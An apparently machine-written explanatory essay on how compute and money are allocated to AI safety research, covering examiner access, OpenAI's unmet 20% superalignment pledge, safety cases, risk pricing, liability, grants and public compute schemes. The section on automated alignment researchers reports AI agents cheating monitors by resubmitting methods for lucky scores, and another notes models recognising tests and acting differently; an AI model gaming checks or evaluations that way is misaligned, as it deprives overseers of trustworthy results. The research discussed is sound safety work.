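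The application schemes also suit safety research poorly. Both companies ask applicants about their defensive work and their permission to test particular systems. A university group that studies deception in models may have no certified penetration testers and no system to defend. In June, Anthropic said it would prioritise safety testers, among other groups, in later expansions of Project Glasswing.

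A developer that chooses its own examiners has a conflict of interest. Suppose five honest research groups, using different methods, would find dangerous behaviour in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of runs. If the developer uses earlier reports to pick the two groups that tend to find the least, the published average will be 3% instead of 6%. Examiners who want to be invited back also have a reason to be lenient.

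Anthropic's rules for security teams let the company narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. This makes sense when applied to customers, but a good safety test can look a lot like misuse, so examiners under such rules would depend on Anthropic to tell the difference.

Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to its own risk assessment teams' access, which would go much further than the schemes for security teams. Evaluators embedded in a company could examine a model before its release and ask about tests with awkward results. But they would still depend on the company if it chose them, paid them and decided what they could publish. An outside body could reduce this dependence by selecting the evaluators and paying them from a common fund, with access guaranteed for a fixed period.

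Government evaluators have more bargaining power than academics because a government can stop a release, as the suspension of Mythos 5 showed. But they may have their own conflicts of interest. The US government uses Astra's restricted capabilities and helps decide who gets Specialized Access from Anthropic, so it would be testing models that it uses or helps to ration.

### Initial access rights and the highest bidder

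The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people could bargain without cost, the initial allocation of rights would not affect efficiency, because whoever valued a right most would buy it. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) apply this argument to AI. They conclude that because bargaining over compute is costly, the initial allocation of access rights affects efficiency as well as fairness.

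Suppose an advertising company and a public laboratory want the same block of tokens. The company would earn $1,500 from it. The laboratory would use it to study antibiotic resistance, which would be worth $20,000 to future patients, but it has only $500. The company would win an auction. The patients would gain by paying the laboratory to outbid the company, but thousands of people who don't know that they will fall ill cannot easily organise a payment. If the laboratory had held the tokens from the start and valued the research at more than $1,500, it would not have sold them to the company.

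Litowitz and colleagues accept the usual case for selling to the highest bidder, that prices collect information and discourage waste, but object that markets neglect research like the laboratory's. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that buyers cannot know what information is worth until they have it, and conclude that markets will favour routine commercial questions over exploratory ones.

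Arrow pointed out that buyers cannot know the value of information before they have it. This is a weaker objection to markets than it seems, because an official assigning tokens would not know the value of an answer in advance either. A customer can at least try a few cheap questions before buying more.

The laboratory can buy ordinary tokens at the same price as anyone else, but it lacks the money. A grant of $1,100 would let it outbid the advertising company, and the price would still reflect how much others wanted the tokens. Litowitz and colleagues also consider public funding, so their position is compatible with selling most tokens and subsidising some buyers.

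It is unclear how often one person's question displaces another's. By one estimate, AI's electricity use in the United States in 2028 could support 2,200 short questions a day for every person in the world, or 225 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, if electricity use matches the highest forecast and none of it goes to training. Few people would type 225 questions a day, but agents can use far more tokens than people do, and a chip shortage can limit use long before electricity runs out.

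The argument about initial rights is much stronger for restricted capabilities, because developers forbid the trades that would correct a poor initial allocation. They do so because free resale would defeat the vetting. OpenAI bars approved customers from reselling Daybreak access, so a bank that hardly uses its approval cannot sell it to a hospital that needs it. An auction would not solve this problem, since it would admit anyone with enough money.

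Both companies allow a controlled alternative to resale. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how approved partners can use its cyber models in their products and services. Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for customers, who receive only finished results reviewed by the firm's staff. A hospital that could not pass the vetting might therefore still benefit from a restricted model by hiring a firm that had passed.

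## Deciding how much goes to safety

A company that makes its models safer pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to rivals and to people who never bought its products. If it counts only its own gains, it will tend to spend less on safety than would be best for everyone.

The example of three teams sharing 100 chips shows how large the gap can be. The company valued *x* chips of safety research at 20 ln *x*, in thousands of dollars a week. If the research is worth the same amount again to outsiders, its value to society is 40 ln *x*. The best split is then the earlier one of about 42, 25 and 33 chips, at a shadow price of 1.2, which gives safety research about 13 more chips than it had.

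If the company moved to these shares, outsiders would gain about $10,200 a week and the company would lose about $4,400. The outsiders could in principle pay the company to make the change, but they are rival developers and millions of strangers, and each has a reason to let someone else pay.

If the company sold chips to its teams at 1.2 each, the safety team would buy only 17, because the team would count only the value to the company. A subsidy of 0.6 per chip would halve the price and lead the team to buy 33. The subsidy would cost $20,000 a week, more than half of it for chips the company had already given to safety. Subsidizing only the chips beyond the first 20 would cost $8,000, but the company could then claim it had planned to buy fewer than 20.

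### Competition and the cost of delay

Safety work also takes time, which is expensive when a rival is about to release a similar model. Suppose two developers could each test a new model for another month. For each model, the extra month would avoid $900 million of expected harm, $200 million of which would fall on the developer. A developer that waits alone loses $400 million in sales to its rival, but if both wait, neither loses sales.

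Each developer is $200 million better off releasing immediately than waiting, whatever the other does. But if both release immediately, each is $200 million worse off than if both had waited, and outsiders bear another $1.4 billion of expected harm. Both developers would therefore benefit from a rule that made them both wait.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) also argues that without breakthroughs in safety research, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who take more risks. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company sees its position similarly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its research.

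Companies have their own reasons to pay for safety. Customers avoid models that leak their data or delete their files, and a serious accident could ruin a developer. These reasons are strongest for faults that customers notice quickly and much weaker for research into dangers that may appear only in later models, perhaps at another company. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic, in a draft of its prospectus, called the returns on its safety investments unclear and warned that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

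### Promising a fixed share

The simplest remedy is to reserve a fixed share of resources for safety. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn's half-dozen unnamed sources all said the team never received close to 20%, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

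The wording of the promise would have made it hard to enforce even if OpenAI had wanted to keep it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. OpenAI could also have put off most of the compute until the last year. It said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted alignment work done elsewhere in the company toward the promise.

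The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount of compute promised while the company kept growing. If "secured" meant about as much as OpenAI was running at the end of 2023, 20% of it was about 1.2% of what the company had two years later, because its compute had grown roughly 17-fold. The promise would have covered more if it included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

In a 2024 *Science* article, Bengio and colleagues proposed a much larger commitment. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, comparable to their spending on capabilities. They noted that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. But they did not calculate the marginal value of safety research, so the one-third figure is a judgement about priorities. Its similarity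 to the 33 chips in the three-team example is a coincidence, since that example uses made-up values.

Developers seem to be far below that level, although they disclose little and their figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's 6% was safety's share of all the compute used for its AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Safety's share of the AI-driven part of that work was 12%, The Indian Express reported. If the 6% share also applied to the first half of 2026, safety would have used about $360 million of the roughly $5.9 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use. A third of that spending would have been nearly $2 billion. Safety's share of compute is probably lower than its share of the whole budget, because safety research uses more staff for each chip, but the draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending.

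Outsiders can also estimate a lab's priorities by counting its publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 analysis, found a clear downward trend in safety's share of Anthropic's publications. Its author warns that the company may just be publishing more about its products, in which case safety's share of its research could have stayed the same.

### Relabelling and waste

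A fixed share gives a company a reason to classify more of its work as safety. Suppose a developer must raise the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 15%, and already spends another 10% training models to follow instructions more reliably. That training makes models less likely to do something harmful, but also more useful to customers. If the developer reclassifies it as safety, it meets the target without changing how it uses its compute.

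No agreed definition rules this out. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research. Bengio and colleagues, however, include reliability in new situations, biases, and defences against misuse among the problems their third should cover. A company can also change what it means by safety. According to Kahn, after OpenAI disbanded its team, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach that put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones.

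The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to enforce a minimum share of compute for safety without settling what counts as safety work. Companies would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat. The minimum would start at about 5% of compute, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted it, and could later rise to 25%. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

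Some of the most useful experiments need a company's newest models and production code, which it does not want to publish. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions. But for each exception, the auditors would have to judge whether the unpublished work is really safety research, which the publication rule was supposed to avoid.

Even an honest fixed share controls only how much compute goes to safety. A safety team that must use 20% of the chips can fill them with experiments from which it learns nothing, much as Google's teams ran unimportant jobs to protect their quotas. A fixed share also doesn't adjust when the value of safety research changes. In the three-team example, the best safety share is one third for a cluster of any size, but only because every team's value follows the same kind of curve. If outsiders gained 5 ln *x* instead of 20 ln *x*, the best share would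 be about 24%.

### Whether safety work can use more compute

A larger share would achieve little if safety teams lacked the people to use it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer the most direct evidence that AI can do part of the work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests.

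For each fault, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeated a cycle:

1. An AI researcher reads a survey of earlier work and the other researchers' results, then writes up a method for retraining the model.
2. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data.
3. The researcher trains the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
4. Separate software scores the model on several safety tests and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly fallen.
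5. The researchers share the result and start again.

The top-ranked method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on a safety test that the AI researchers had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The AI researchers surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

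The contest was unequal because the people had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, while the best AI method came from about 150 attempts. The cost difference is still large enough to matter, at about $4 an hour for an AI researcher and $150 for a person.

The experiment shows that safety research can expand despite a shortage of staff, but it used too little compute to show that safety teams could make good use of a third of a large developer's chips. Training 1,601 methods for half an hour each takes about 800 chip-hours. At the November price of $6.53 an hour for an H200, that would cost roughly $5,200, not counting the tests or the cost of running the AI researchers.

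Some safety work may need far more compute. Chen and colleagues point out that harder faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so testing each idea would take many long runs. They also used Claude Sonnet 5 to retrain a larger model, an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model reached an alignment score of 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

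Automation works best for faults that existing tests can measure. Without a reliable test, an AI researcher has no measure of progress, and people may miss its mistakes. The monitors caught AI researchers cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, most often when they resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score. Chen and colleagues note that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

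### Taking the compute from customers or from research

In the three-team example, the safety team's extra chips came from both other teams. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks when taking chips from customers does less harm than taking them from capability research. Cutting service to customers leaves capability progress on schedule. Cutting capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it delays better models for customers and prolongs the period of danger.

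Gan models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the top human experts. The developer starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers. Gan assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and treats it as a scenario, not an estimate.

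If customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of their service over the period, a steady safety share of about 15% is possible, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 58%. Using more of the safety compute early, when each chip provides less value to customers, lowers it to about 51%. These reductions depend on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. In the model, half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns, so tripling the safety share speeds up learning by only about 36%.

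Where the compute for extra safety work should come from depends largely on what happens to capability research's chips when the 18 months end and it no longer needs them. If those chips can serve customers at once, delay loses a lot of value, and the compute should come from customers' share. If they cannot, some should come from capability research as well. The recommendation changes at the point where customers would receive about 63.5% of all compute after the period.

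The answer also changes if research uses more than about 64% of compute at the start, because a small cut then causes less delay. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. If all of that were research, it would point to taking the compute from capability research, but Gan notes that it includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. A different assumption about how quickly extra service loses its value can also reverse the result.

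Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow down. In Gan's model, the best plans cut capability research most at the start, because an early delay gives safety researchers more time before every later advance. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with the safety work. In the baseline, Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout, which favours slowing down early. If AI makes that research much faster, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest it might for some problems, the case for waiting is stronger.

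A regulator might have to set a fixed share before knowing how well safety research works. In Gan's tests, not knowing this added at most 0.28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe in the ten cases where safety work did nothing for capabilities. When safety work also made models more capable, not knowing this in advance could add 5.9 points, even with the smaller cuts to customers' service. So the unclear boundary between safety and capabilities work would be a problem even if every company reported its work honestly.

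### Requiring proof before training or release

A regulator can set the level of safety a company must achieve rather than the amount it must spend. The company then has to devote as many resources as it needs to reach that level, or postpone the model. Bengio and colleagues recommend safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. Aviation and medical-device companies already prepare them. The developer would have to prove that its system's risks fall within limits set by the government, which would employ experts to check the argument.

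The amount of safety work then adjusts to the model. A developer can easily show that a weak model cannot break into a power grid, but showing this for a strong model may take months of tests and new safeguards. Under a fixed share, the developer would have to devote the same percentage to safety in both cases.

A requirement also gives companies a reason to find safety methods that use less compute. Suppose the company with 100 chips must pass a safety review, and its current methods require 45 of them. If the safety team finds a method that needs only 30, the other teams get 15 chips back. Under a rule that 45% of compute must go to safety, the other teams would get no chips back, because safety work would still have to use 45.

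Requiring safety research to pass a review, however many chips that takes, can divert too many chips from other work. If safety research takes 45 chips, another chip would be worth about 1.45 to each of the other teams but only 0.89 to society in safety research, even counting the benefit to outsiders. The requirement makes sense only if passing the review prevents a larger harm that the formula 40 ln *x* leaves out, such as a disaster that happens only when a safeguard is missing altogether.

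Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But a company that sets its own safety requirements can also relax them, and the pressure to do so grows the longer a delay keeps it from making sales.

The requirement is only as good as the tests used to enforce it. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot reliably rule them out, and that a model may behave differently during testing. Anthropic told investors that a model's ability to recognise a test is a "significant limitation" on its safety assessments. If a company can pass by training the model to do well on the test, it may spend a lot and leave the model just as dangerous in use.

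Requirements also do little for research that will matter only to later models. Once a company has passed the review, the requirement gives it no reason to spend more on safety, and the quickest way to pass is to fix the model at hand. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to set aside a small fixed share for long-term research and to submit a safety case for each release.

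A requirement can also apply only after a model or method becomes dangerous. IFP, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers, developing applications or making the research safer. This avoids burdening companies before the risk is serious, but it leaves them less time to build up the safety research they will need.

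### Charging for risk

A planner can treat risk like chips, as something limited that projects compete for. Let *h*<sub>i</sub> be the expected harm from project *i*, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. The earlier problem of dividing *S* chips then gains a second limit:

maximise Σ *v*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) subject to Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *S* and Σ *h*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) ≤ *R*,

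where *R* is the most expected harm the planner will allow. This limit has its own shadow price, μ for a unit of expected harm, alongside λ for a chip. A project should grow until

*v*<sub>i</sub>′(*x*<sub>i</sub>) = λ + μ × *h*<sub>i</sub>′(*x*<sub>i</sub>).

Each extra chip must therefore be worth at least its price plus a charge for the harm it adds. Safety research reduces harm, so its charge is negative and works as a subsidy. Suppose the 20 ln *x* that outsiders gain from safety research is all avoided harm. If μ is 1, a dollar of expected harm costs a dollar, and the safety team earns a credit of 0.6 for its 33rd chip, which equals the subsidy the team needed at the start.

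Here is an example in which chips are plentiful and only harm is limited. A company has three possible projects and may cause at most $40 million of expected harm:

| Project | Value in $ million | Expected harm in $ million | Value per dollar of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Research agent | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Cyber agent | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |

The company should carry out the first two projects, which use up $30 million of the limit, and half of the cyber project if it can do half. Permitting another dollar of harm would allow another $1.50 worth of the cyber project, so μ is 1.5. Suppose the safety team can cut the research agent's expected harm from $20 million to $12 million. At $1.50 per dollar of expected harm, this saves the project $12 million in charges, so its managers would pay for the safety work if it cost less than that. No one has to decide in advance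 what share of the budget safety should get, or what counts as safety research.

The AI Futures Project considers a direct limit on risk the best of its options in principle. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that risk to stay below 1% a month. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, and to withdraw a model that misbehaved instead of just slowing down. Permits weighted by risk would also let companies trade their allowances.

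Such a limit would still permit enormous risks. If three companies each ran a 1% risk each month, the chance of a catastrophe over 18 months would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project itself contrasts its figure with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours.

The larger weakness is that nobody knows the probabilities well. Suppose a project is worth $200 million and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. At a price of 1, the charge depends on the estimated chance of the disaster:

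| Estimated chance | Charge | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | Go ahead |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Go ahead |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Stop |

Experts may disagree by more than a factor of 100, and no record of past disasters can show who is right. Averaging their estimates does not solve this. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the average is about 2%, and the company breaks the limit. Without the third assessor, the average is 0.55% and the company passes. The choice of assessors may matter more than anything the company does to reduce risk, so companies will lobby over it. A government could also choose assessors to punish a company it disliked.

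Some decisions depend less on the probability of catastrophe. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the benefit of extra safety compute changes a lot, but the conclusion about who should pay for it stays the same. A rough estimate may therefore be good enough for choosing between two ways of reducing risk, even when it is too uncertain for setting a charge.

### Liability and insurance

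Courts can put a price on risk without estimating it beforehand. A developer that has to pay for all the harm its models cause will count that harm as a cost when deciding how much to spend on safety. Bengio and colleagues would hold developers liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harm from releasing powerful systems whose behaviour they cannot predict.

Insurance turns this possible future cost into a regular bill. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. An insurer would charge at least $20 million a year to cover it. If better monitoring halved the chance and the insurer could verify this, the premium could fall by $10 million a year, so the developer would save money if the monitoring cost less than that. The insurer also has a reason to examine the developer carefully, because it loses money if it underestimates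 the risk.

Insurers are good at pricing frequent, separate accidents such as car crashes. But they have almost no past claims to help them estimate the risk of a major AI disaster, and a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. An insurer can respond by charging a large margin, refusing to cover the worst cases or capping its payments. If it caps payments, the premium no longer reflects the full risk of the most harmful accidents.

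Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent damage that exceeds what it can pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A developer with $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, by thezvi's account, so it could not pay such a claim from its cash either. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no court to hear the case.

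As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts could award extra damages after a smaller accident that might easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay for some of the risk before a disaster. But a court would need to estimate how likely the disaster had been, so the uncertainty about probabilities would remain.

Liability also covers only the harm a company's own models do, so research that prevents accidents at rival companies still needs a subsidy or grant.

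### How outside funders choose projects

Grants can support research whose benefits are too widely spread for any company to pay for, but they are small compared with developers' own budgets. One of the larger grants was the $7.5 million OpenAI gave to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. That is about 0.04% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. OpenAI argues that developers should do the alignment work that needs the strongest models and a lot of compute, and that outsiders can explore different ideas. This division partly reflects who has the chips, since outsiders with enough compute and model access could do both kinds of work.

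The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants largely for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a procedure close to the economists' marginal values. Many other funders have staff or a panel pick the best proposals. At the Fund, several advisers, called recommenders, each estimate how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. Software calculates grants from these estimates, and the donors decide how much weight to give each adviser.

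Suppose one adviser has $300,000 to divide between two groups and gives these values to each successive $100,000:

| Amount | Interpretability group | Evaluation group |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 7 |
| Second $100,000 | 4 | 6 |
| Third $100,000 | 1 | 2 |

The interpretability group, which studies how models work inside, gets $100,000 and the evaluation group gets $200,000. A panel that only ranked the groups might have given all the money to the first one.

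The fund designed the procedure to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. If three advisers rate one project 9, 0 and 0 and another 4, 4 and 4, the second has the higher average, but the first still gets some money if each adviser controls a third of the budget. This suits a field in which experts disagree about which research will work, but one adviser's mistake or conflict of interest can be enough to fund a bad project. An adviser may also give a good project a low rating because they expect someone else to fund it.

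Under all of these methods, funders pay for plans, so they can spend money without getting results. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. For instance, a government could promise $50 million for a test that reliably detects deception in models that weren't used to develop it. The government would pay nothing if nobody succeeded, but researchers would need other funding until they succeeded, and someone would have to define "reliably" in advance.

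## Governments as allocators of compute

Money does not help a university team that cannot find chips to rent, so some governments give researchers chip time instead. Governments also subsidise chip rental for favoured buyers and limit how many chips companies may sell abroad.

### Applying for public compute

Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Of those who answered, 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

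In the United States, such researchers can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. NAIRR is not a single machine. It gives out time on university supercomputers, along with cloud capacity and model access that companies donate. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, describe how an application proceeds:

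1. A researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages at any time. It explains the goal, calculates the compute needed and describes the team.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds that take place about once a month.
3. A committee with a representative of every provider matches the selected proposals to machines. It can change the machine or the amount.
4. Successful applicants hear within three months and get onto the machine one to three weeks later.
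5. The project has up to 12 months to use its hours. It must report on its progress and share its results openly.

*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. Reviewers had therefore approved roughly half of all requests, and a larger share of those decided if some were still pending. NSF says the pilot had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026.

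The machines are small by the standards of AI companies. Michael and Middelkoop list five federally supported systems with H100s or the related GH200s, which together had 1,360 of these chips in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had roughly 1,300 times as much compute a few months later. NAIRR also shares some of the systems with other programmes. According to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*, two of the machines, Delta and DeltaAI, provide NAIRR projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million GPU-hours a year on the older A100 chip, or about 300 A100s running continuously.

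NAIRR also receives donated computing time, but it cannot count on it. In September 2025, Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's cloud offerings were all "on pause". Companies have most reason to withdraw donated time during a shortage, when they could sell it at a high price.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of one large machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has had about 5,448 Nvidia chips since its launch in July 2025, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A second machine in Cambridge, Zenith, replaced the smaller Dawn in October 2026. The public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) runs the application process for AIRR.

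UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine could deliver in a year if every chip ran constantly. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, so the total could cover 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Applications closed on 17 July, and the first projects could start 38 days later.

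Applicants reviewed each other's proposals. Each received up to five, and anyone who missed the reviewing deadline lost their own application. UKRI placed applicants and their reviewers in different pools, so reviewers could not improve their own ranking by marking down a proposal. It then sorted the applications into three tiers. The top tier received compute hours first, with a lottery if there were too few, and the middle tier could receive what remained, also using a lottery. Officials made the final decision.

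Reviewers can often tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but not the 20th best from the 21st. Drawing lots between those two saves argument and has little effect on the quality of the projects chosen. The lottery does more harm if it covers a tier so broad that an excellent project can lose to a merely competent one.

Academic projects get compute for free, but businesses must spend some of their own money, because granted compute can cover at most 70% of a small company's costs for a feasibility study and 45% for experimental development. Sharing the cost gives businesses a reason not to apply for projects they consider worthless, which a free grant does not.

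Smaller awards are quicker. The table also includes the European Union's AI Factories, centres built around its public supercomputers. They give small companies a share of the time on these machines for free. The details come from Michael and Middelkoop, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, and two pages from EuroHPC JU, which manages the European machines, *AI Factories Access Calls* and *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

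| Route | Size of award | How applications are chosen | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Start-Up | Capped amount on one system, for up to 3 months | Review of a short form | Decision within 2 weeks |
| UK Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours in 3 months | Light review by an official, with a lottery if needed | Access in about a month |
| EU Playground | Small trials | First come, first served | Access within 2 working days |
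| EU Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours in 3 months | First come, first served | Approval within 4 working days |
| EU Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours in up to a year | Evaluation of competing proposals | Two deadlines a month |

For the Playground route, EuroHPC JU checks only whether the applicant is eligible and the job is technically sound. This works well while there is room for everyone, but once the machines are full, a company with a better project has to wait behind those that applied earlier.

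### What reviewers can and cannot judge

Reviewers are good at catching inflated requests. Michael and Middelkoop describe a team that asked for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The team cited similar experiments that had needed between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours, but never explained how many experiments it planned. Another team, whose request Michael and Middelkoop call excellent, planned 200 training runs and calculated its request from that number and the cited, measured time of an earlier run. Reviewers could check that calculation, but Google's planners have nothing similar to check when a team simply names a number of chips.

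A sound estimate of the GPU-hours a project will use does not show what those hours would be worth to other projects. Reviewers usually score a proposal at the size requested. If a project requests 100,000 GPU-hours but could get 90% of its results with half of them, the planner cannot tell this from a high score and may allocate 50,000 hours to the last 10% while another team gets nothing. Reviewers could instead value successive blocks of hours, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers value successive amounts of money. NAIRR's matching committee can at least reduce a request.

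Several criteria also favour people who already have compute. NAIRR's reviewers look for experience at a similar scale, and the British open call asked about earlier use of GPUs. A good researcher who has never had a cluster will do badly on both. Start-Up and Gateway awards help these researchers gather evidence for a larger request, and Gateway gives newcomers priority in its top tier.

Use of American public computing is still concentrated at the most research-intensive universities. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at these universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These universities also employ many of the people who need large machines, so the concentration does not prove that reviewers were biased. But their staff get more help with applications, while a lecturer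 with a heavy teaching load has to find time to write one alone.

Slow access is another weakness. An AI researcher who uses the results of one experiment to choose the next may not want to wait three months to run it. Two of the lessons Antypas listed from NAIRR's first year were that access may need to be faster and more interactive, and that the largest projects may need consortia.

Governments also have to decide which subjects qualify. NAIRR's focus areas include work on making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy, so safety researchers qualify easily. The British open call gave priority to AI for scientific discovery, fusion, medicine and other sciences. A team studying deception in language models could apply, but it would have to present its work as one of these. Reviewers judge proposals by the government's ranking of goals and have little chance to question that ranking.

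### Hours that nobody uses

Researchers who receive free GPU-hours get no bill that would prompt them to use the hours soon. Isambard's *Accounting* explains why this matters on a shared machine. Suppose a cluster can deliver 1,000 GPU-hours a week for ten weeks, and ten projects hold 1,000 hours each. Five projects use their hours evenly, and the other five save all of theirs for the last two weeks. Half the cluster sits idle for the first eight weeks. In the last two, the late projects want 5,000 hours but only 1,000 are free, so they lose 4,000 of the hours they were promised.

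Isambard's operators cancel any hours left at the end of a project. Some awards also set minimum usage for each month or quarter, and the project loses any part of that minimum it does not use. This spreads the work out but creates the same "use-it-or-lose-it" problem as Google's static pools, because a team waiting for data may run pointless jobs to keep its allocation.

British officials reduce the risk by releasing GPU-hours in stages. Under UKRI (2025) rules, a team that has never held a small award must spend a month proving that its plan works at scale before it gets the whole of a larger Innovator award. One test is whether it has used at least 10,000 GPU-hours. Gateway projects that have used more than 90% of their hours can ask for another 50%. Both rules direct hours to teams that have shown they can use them, though heavy use does not necessarily produce useful results.

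Isambard charges a job hours according to the largest fraction it takes of a machine's GPUs, processors or memory, a method that resembles Dominant Resource Fairness. A job that takes half the GPUs and all the processors is charged for the whole machine, because nobody else can use the remaining GPUs.

Reservations can raise GPU use too. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes an American research cluster with more than 1,400 GPUs of many kinds. Average GPU use rose from 21% to 31% after the operators introduced reservations for A100s. Demand for the best chips was also growing, so the reservations may not explain the whole increase. Even 31% is far below the 75% in Google's static pool, which suggests that public programmes could gain a lot from better scheduling before they buy more chips.

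Governments can also take back computing time they have allocated. UKRI reserves the right to pause a project on Isambard-AI when an urgent national need arises. This makes the system more useful in an emergency but less dependable for users with deadlines, such as students finishing a thesis.

### Paying part of the rent

A government can subsidise the rental of privately owned chips instead of running its own supercomputer. India does this through the IndiaAI Mission, which its cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 103.7 billion rupees over five years. Private data-centre companies bid to supply each type of chip, and the government asks the other bidders to match the lowest bid. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies then apply for chip time, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost.

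By late 2025 the scheme covered about 38,000 accelerators, and users paid an average of around 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. If every user had received the full 40% subsidy, the price before the subsidy would have been about 108 rupees. The 65-rupee average includes chips weaker than an H100, so it is not directly comparable with the $1.70 an hour that SemiAnalysis recorded for H100s that October.

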